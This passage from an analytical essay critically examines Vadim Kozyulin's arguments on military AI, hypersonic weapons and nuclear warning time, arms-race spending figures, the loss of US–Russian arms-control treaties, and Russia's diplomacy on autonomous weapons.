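Kozyulin does not work out how these capabilities become more dangerous in combination. The PIR Center's *Chapter 5. Assessing Development of New Types of Conventional Weapons* (2024) describes a scenario it calls a "Boogeyman" for Russian military thought. In it, non-nuclear weapons hit everything they can destroy, which frees more nuclear weapons for the hardest targets. Missile defences then intercept the few missiles that Russia launches in return. Suppose that a country has 1,000 warheads and its opponent can intercept 50. The defence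 hardly matters against a full attack, because 950 warheads get through. But if a first strike leaves the country with 60 warheads, only ten get through.

The scenario needs every part to work on the first attempt, but according to the same chapter, long-range conventional weapons currently threaten mainly "soft" targets, such as radars, rather than hardened ones. Undetected submarines are also out of reach. In the war in Ukraine, Russia's long-range precision weapons have not had truly strategic effects, according to the chapter, but old Soviet reconnaissance drones that Ukraine converted into weapons have struck Russian nuclear infrastructure fairly effectively. Those attacks support Kozyulin's general point that non-nuclear weapons can reach nuclear forces, although they needed neither hypersonic speed nor advanced AI.

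### Hypersonic weapons and warning time

Kozyulin claimed in 2018 that hypersonic vehicles lead to "a lower nuclear conflict threshold" because they penetrate defences so well. He meant that a conflict would turn nuclear more easily, but he did not explain why. A possible reason is that these weapons fly low, so ground-based radar detects them late.

Because the Earth is curved, a ground radar can detect an object at height *h* only out to a distance of *R* · arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius (about 6,371 km). The table compares a hypersonic glider with a ballistic warhead, assuming that the radar is next to the weapon's target. The speeds are round figures for illustration.

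| | Hypersonic glider | Ballistic warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 40 km | 1,000 km |
| Maximum radar distance | about 710 km | about 3,360 km |
| Speed over the ground | 3 km/s | 6 km/s |
| Time from radar detection to impact | about 4 minutes | about 9 minutes |

Four minutes leaves almost no time to confirm an attack with radar, consult and send an order. A government that fears such an attack might decide to launch on a satellite warning alone, or to strike first. The PIR Center chapter adds that a manoeuvring weapon may keep its target uncertain until late in the flight, and that if a weapon can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the defender doesn't know whether the attack is nuclear. The chapter warns that states might respond by adopting doctrines based on the worst case.

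However, rockets launch the gliders, so infrared satellites can still detect the launch within about a minute. Hypersonic weapons also usually take longer to arrive than ballistic missiles because they fly more slowly. At the speeds in the table, a glider needs nearly 19 minutes to cover 3,360 km. A country with good satellites may therefore have more time in total, but it spends more of that time without radar confirmation. The problem is much more serious for a country with few satellites. So hypersonic weapons add to what Kozyulin calls strategic time pressure, but less than their speed suggests.

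Non-nuclear hypersonic weapons might even raise the nuclear threshold. Stefanovich argues that they let a state delay using nuclear weapons by giving it another way to hit important targets. Kozyulin comes close to this view in the same 2018 article, where he says that hypersonic missiles could serve as a deterrent alongside nuclear weapons. The effect probably depends on the target, because a non-nuclear strike on a bridge may postpone nuclear use but one on a nuclear command center could provoke it.

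AI has little to do with the warning problem. Hypersonic weapons get their speed from rockets and engines, their survival in flight depends on heat-resistant materials, and the low flight path that delays radar detection does not depend on AI. Kozyulin lists hypersonic technology among the military uses of AI in his slides but does not say what AI does for it. Stefanovich expects smarter onboard control to make these weapons more capable, and AI can also help find their targets by analysing satellite data.

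### Russia's own hypersonic weapons

Kozyulin's examples are one-sided. In 2018 he named the American X-43A, a NASA test aircraft that last flew in 2004. In the slides he links hypersonic weapons to Prompt Global Strike, an American plan for rapid long-range attack. He is fairer in his UN chapter, where he acknowledges that Russia sped up development of its own hypersonic missiles, though he presents this as a response to American missile defence.

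Stefanovich writes that Russia leads the world in deploying hypersonic weapons and has used them. He names the Avangard glider, the Zircon cruise missile, the air-launched Kinzhal and the intermediate-range Oreshnik. According to the PIR Center chapter, Avangard is purely nuclear, but Russia's other systems can generally carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, while the United States says all its hypersonic projects are non-nuclear. If uncertainty about the warhead lowers the nuclear threshold, Russian weapons contribute more to the problem than the American ones Kozyulin names.

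Stefanovich doesn't accept that hypersonic weapons are a problem so far. He thinks Russia's have been more stabilising than destabilising. He sees the danger in a future where the United States may have many more of them and defences may also improve. His view of Russia's weapons is reasonable for Avangard, since a glider that can get past missile defences makes Russian retaliation more certain. It is much less convincing for weapons such as Kinzhal, which can threaten command centres and airfields at short notice. Stefanovich himself says that no disruptive technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising, because the effect depends on how a state uses it.

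### When belief is enough

Sanchez's findings would not reassure a government that did not believe them. Spindel argues in her introduction to the United Nations volume that the "mere perception" that AI could make a disarming attack possible is destabilising, whether or not it is accurate. A state that expects to lose its weapons may feel pressure to use them first. Kozyulin's chapter does not go this far, although the argument would make his claims matter even where the technology falls short of expectations. The PIR Center chapter makes a similar point about hypersonic weapons and suggests that people naturally overestimate an opponent's strength and underestimate their own. Stefanovich also considers the perceived scale of a threat crucial.

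The argument is sound, but not every fear creates pressure to strike first. A government that thinks its submarines may become visible in 2040 can build quieter ones, protect their patrol areas better or rely more on mobile land-based missiles. Those responses may fuel an arms race, but they don't require anyone to fire. The pressure becomes acute only if leaders believe, during a crisis, that the opponent can destroy nearly all their forces at once and is about to try. Submarines make that belief hard to sustain, because a hidden one is safer waiting than revealing its position by launching. Fear for missile silos and command centers is more likely to push a government into firing early, because their locations are known.

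## The arms race and the loss of US–Russian arms control

A government that fears its retaliatory forces will become vulnerable years from now has time to build something in response. Kozyulin believes that new technology pushes states to arm even without a specific threat, a pressure he calls "technological dictate". In his 2019 note, he describes it as a process in which emerging technologies demand military use, either to modernise existing weapons or to create new ones. His examples include AI, lasers, 5G networks, exoskeletons and cyborg insects.

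### Technological dictate

The argument depends on fear of rivals, because technology alone does not force states to adopt it. Kozyulin writes that a state that lags in this race may never catch up. Leaders who believe this have reason to adopt a technology before they know whether it is useful.

Kozyulin's evidence for this fear is mostly Russian. In his chapter in the United Nations volume, he reports that Russia's armed forces and arms makers believe they lost two decades to neglect and underfunding. He shares their worry and writes that Russia "cannot afford to save on military AI" because doing so could lead to a catastrophic strategic loss. In support he quotes Marc Benioff, who predicted that countries with the best AI would be richer, healthier and better at war. Benioff heads the software company Salesforce and is a weak authority on strategy.

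The same chapter contains a counterexample. The Russian Defence Ministry adopted a programme for military robots in 2000, and engineers built and tested experimental ground robots. The work never reached full development, and research stopped. A new programme began only in 2015. A state can evidently stop developing a military technology for years, even after building prototypes.

In his 2026 slides, Kozyulin uses a stronger term, "technological predetermination", and compares the present with the years before 1914. He says European general staffs drew inspiration from railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilisation plans. He calls this the mechanism of the slide into the First World War but does not explain how it worked. The usual explanation is that railways moved armies to the frontier on a fixed timetable, so a country that mobilised late risked being attacked before it was ready.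 Once one power began, the others felt they had to follow, and diplomats ran out of time. On that explanation, the analogy supports his argument about time pressure better than his argument about an arms race.

It also fits poorly with predetermination, because conscription and mobilisation plans were government decisions. Kozyulin's own table pairs the railways and telegraph of 1905 with Germany's Schlieffen Plan for a short war, and the artillery and machine guns of 1914–15 with a long war of attrition. The planners misjudged what the weapons of their time would do, and governments could misjudge AI in the same way.

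### Asymmetric responses

Kozyulin doubts that any country can again hold a monopoly like the American nuclear monopoly of 1945, which lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949. He argues that the world has become so vulnerable that even a weak state can do enormous damage, for example through cyber operations. But if that is true, falling behind is less disastrous than he suggests, because a country that is behind can still deter an attack.

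His UN chapter gives two examples of the destructive "asymmetric" weapons that a country that has fallen behind might turn to. One is a nuclear missile placed on the ocean floor, which a senior Russian legislator confirmed in 2017 had been deployed. The other is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that, he writes, could hit ports and coastal cities with a warhead of up to 100 megatons. He expects military AI to lead to a new generation of such weapons, but neither of his examples is a response to AI.

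Other Russian experts see asymmetry as a source of stability. Karaganov and Suslov (2019), in *Новое понимание и пути укрепления многосторонней стратегической стабильности* ("A new understanding of multilateral strategic stability and ways to strengthen it"), wrote up a discussion at the Russian Foreign Ministry. They argue that Russia's newest weapons guarantee devastating retaliation for 10 to 15 years, whatever the United States builds, so Russia can stay out of an arms race. This contradicts Kozyulin's claim that Russia cannot afford to economise. Their argument is stronger for now, but by their own estimate the guarantee may expire between 2029 and 2034, and states have to start developing new weapons long before they need them.

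### What the spending figures show

Kozyulin takes his figures for 2019 from Vladimir Putin, who told an Italian newspaper that Russia spent about $48 billion on defence and the United States more than $700 billion. This ratio of about 15 to 1 overstates the American advantage, because soldiers and weapons cost much less in Russia. The Russian figure may also be incomplete. According to Kozyulin's UN chapter, secret items in the draft federal budget for 2019 came to 3 trillion roubles, or about $47 billion at the chapter's exchange rate. Some of this probably overlaps with the $48 billion, but he does not say how much.

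The official figure for Russian military research spending is hardly usable. Russia told the United Nations that it spent 687 million roubles, about $11 million, in 2016. Kozyulin acknowledges that Russia leaves some spending unpublished, yet he repeats the figure in a 2026 chapter. The national AI programme he describes in that chapter was to cost up to 90 billion roubles over six years, more than 20 times as much per year.

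The 2026 slides compare American spending in 2010 and 2024. The percentages are calculated correctly from Kozyulin's figures, which appear not to be adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 44 per cent over the period, so the last column of the table is roughly adjusted for inflation.

| United States | 2010 | 2024 | Change | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military budget | $691.2 billion | $873.5 billion | +26% | −12% |
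| Military research and development | $63.3 billion | $145.0 billion | +129% | +59% |

The shift towards research is real but smaller than it looks. SIPRI also found that American military research funding rose by 24 per cent between 2012 and 2021, while arms procurement funding fell by 6.4 per cent. The exact size of the shift depends on definitions. Another of Kozyulin's slides puts total American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, and his two 2019 texts put American military research spending at $69 billion and almost $90 billion for about the same time.

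None of these figures measures spending on AI alone, because military research budgets also cover aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. By Kozyulin's numbers, the first stage of the F-47 fighter costs $20 billion, ten times the maximum that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to invest in AI from 2019 to 2024. Military budgets also leave out most AI spending, because civilian companies do much of the work. His slides put private American investment in AI in 2023 at €62.5 billion. The figures show that the United States is spending more on future weapons, but not that AI is the cause.

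Paul Scharre, the American contributor to the United Nations volume, doubts that there is an AI arms race in the traditional sense, with countries spending ever more on battleships or nuclear weapons. He worries that armed forces will cut back on testing to deploy AI before their rivals. His version of technological dictate is more convincing than Kozyulin's because it doesn't depend on growing budgets, and reduced testing would be dangerous even if nobody gained a lasting lead.

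### The end of the treaties

While Kozyulin was developing his argument, the United States and Russia were losing the treaties that limited their nuclear forces. The 1987 INF Treaty had banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It ended on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. Karaganov and Suslov call the accusation a pretext for escaping limits that no longer suited Washington.

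New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

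When the six months ended, the newspaper Kommersant reported no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the limits temporarily, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The tone improved in November 2026, at least in Russian state media. RIA Novosti reported that the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty covering all nuclear powers was possible. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reports that Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Neither the ambassador's statement nor the Shenzhen agreement limits any weapons.

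Kozyulin says little about any of this. His two 2019 texts and 2026 lecture slides mention neither the INF Treaty, which ended in 2019, nor New START, which expired two months before the lecture. He may have written about the treaties elsewhere, but they play no part in his argument about AI.

The loss of inspections and data exchanges is better evidence for an arms race than the budget figures Kozyulin relies on. Karaganov and Suslov explain that states without reliable information about each other's forces assume the worst. Each suspects the other of seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, and both arm themselves even when it makes no military sense. AI would make this worse, because outsiders can rarely tell what a military system's software can do.

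### Why limits on launchers don't work for software

New START could limit launchers because they are large, slow to build and possible to count. To cheat, a country would have to build an extra launcher and hide it. Suppose instead that a treaty allowed each side 100 armed drones and required a person to approve every strike. Inspectors could count the drones and perhaps examine their software, but the owner could install a different version the next day without changing how the drones look.

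Kozyulin's slides name four obstacles to banning autonomous weapons: a lack of trust, the impossibility of verification, limited radio communication, and electronic warfare. Armed forces want autonomy partly because a drone that loses contact with its operator must act alone or fail. Each side therefore expects the other to keep the capability, and without verification neither can prove it has given up its own. Defining the weapons is also difficult. Kozyulin lists existing Russian air defence systems, cruise missiles and a torpedo under that heading, so a broad ban could cover much of what Russia already has.

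These are good reasons to doubt a ban on software, but not to give up on limiting hardware. In the United Nations volume, Scharre compares controlling AI as a whole to controlling industrialisation, but he thinks states could restrict particular uses. States could still count missiles, or the robot ships that might follow submarines.

Karaganov and Suslov are more sceptical and consider numerical limits obsolete even for nuclear weapons. They argue that precision weapons, missile defence and cyber weapons have made the strategic balance impossible to calculate, and that states should therefore rely on military hotlines and codes of conduct, eventually including one for military AI. They still wanted to extend New START to preserve its transparency measures.

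### Kozyulin's remedies

Kozyulin's 2019 UN chapter suggests that states define military AI, publish data on their new unmanned weapons, and give notice of certain military activities. His model is the Vienna Document, under which states exchange information about their conventional forces. These measures would help rivals judge the size of each other's drone fleets, but not what the drones can do on their own.

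In the 2019 note, Kozyulin appeals for a leader to take up the cause, writing that no existing forum can stop technological dictate. He thought the United States could do it but probably wouldn't, and wondered whether Europe might. His precedent is Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister who called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, when India had only moral authority. Nine years later, a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 130 states eventually joined it. But the treaty left out underground tests, largely because the nuclear powers could not agree on how to verify a ban, and software is far harder to detect than an underground explosion.

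The 2026 slides contain no such appeal. Kozyulin concludes that states cannot ban autonomous weapons or stop their development, that human control may be "indirect", and that each state should choose the form of that control. He had already written in 2019 that the development of military AI "obviously cannot be stopped", so his position has changed less than it seems. But in 2019 he also wrote that international regulation was clearly needed, whereas he now leaves open whether any new binding rules are necessary.

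He still insists that operators must be able to stop a mission in an emergency. This conflicts with his point about electronic warfare, because a jammed weapon can't receive an order to stop. To meet his requirement, it would have to end the mission automatically whenever it lost contact, and so would lose the main advantage he sees in autonomy.

### Russia's diplomacy on military AI

Kozyulin's current position leaves Russia a great deal of freedom, which Russian diplomats have defended. In November 2023 Russia was one of five states to vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, while 164 voted in favour.

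Kozyulin's slide on a later resolution, 79/239, gives the wrong date and the wrong US vote. According to the slide, the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December 2024, with the United States and Russia voting against and China abstaining. The Assembly adopted 79/239, which covers military AI in general, on 24 December. The resolution of 2 December was 79/62, on lethal autonomous weapons, and the slide seems to mix the two. The United States voted for 79/239, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it, so the slide makes Russia look less isolated than it was.

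At talks in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Russia and the United States effectively blocked work on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the news site Lenta.ru. They also had several provisions on human control removed from the text.

Kozyulin said in Lenta.ru on 5 October that Russia's policy consistently stresses the human role, and that using AI does not relieve individuals, commanders or states of responsibility under humanitarian law. He argued that people remain responsible for autonomous weapons because they decide whether to develop, deploy and use them.

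Critics such as Human Rights Watch, whose case Kozyulin summarises in his slides, argue that autonomous weapons would break humanitarian law and make it impossible to establish who was to blame. He has a partial answer, because the law can hold a commander responsible for choosing to use a weapon. But legal responsibility doesn't give the commander control. He may be responsible for a strike he could neither foresee nor stop, and the provisions removed in Geneva concerned control. The difference matters even more between nuclear powers, because punishing a commander for an unlawful attack can't undo the escalation that the attack caused.
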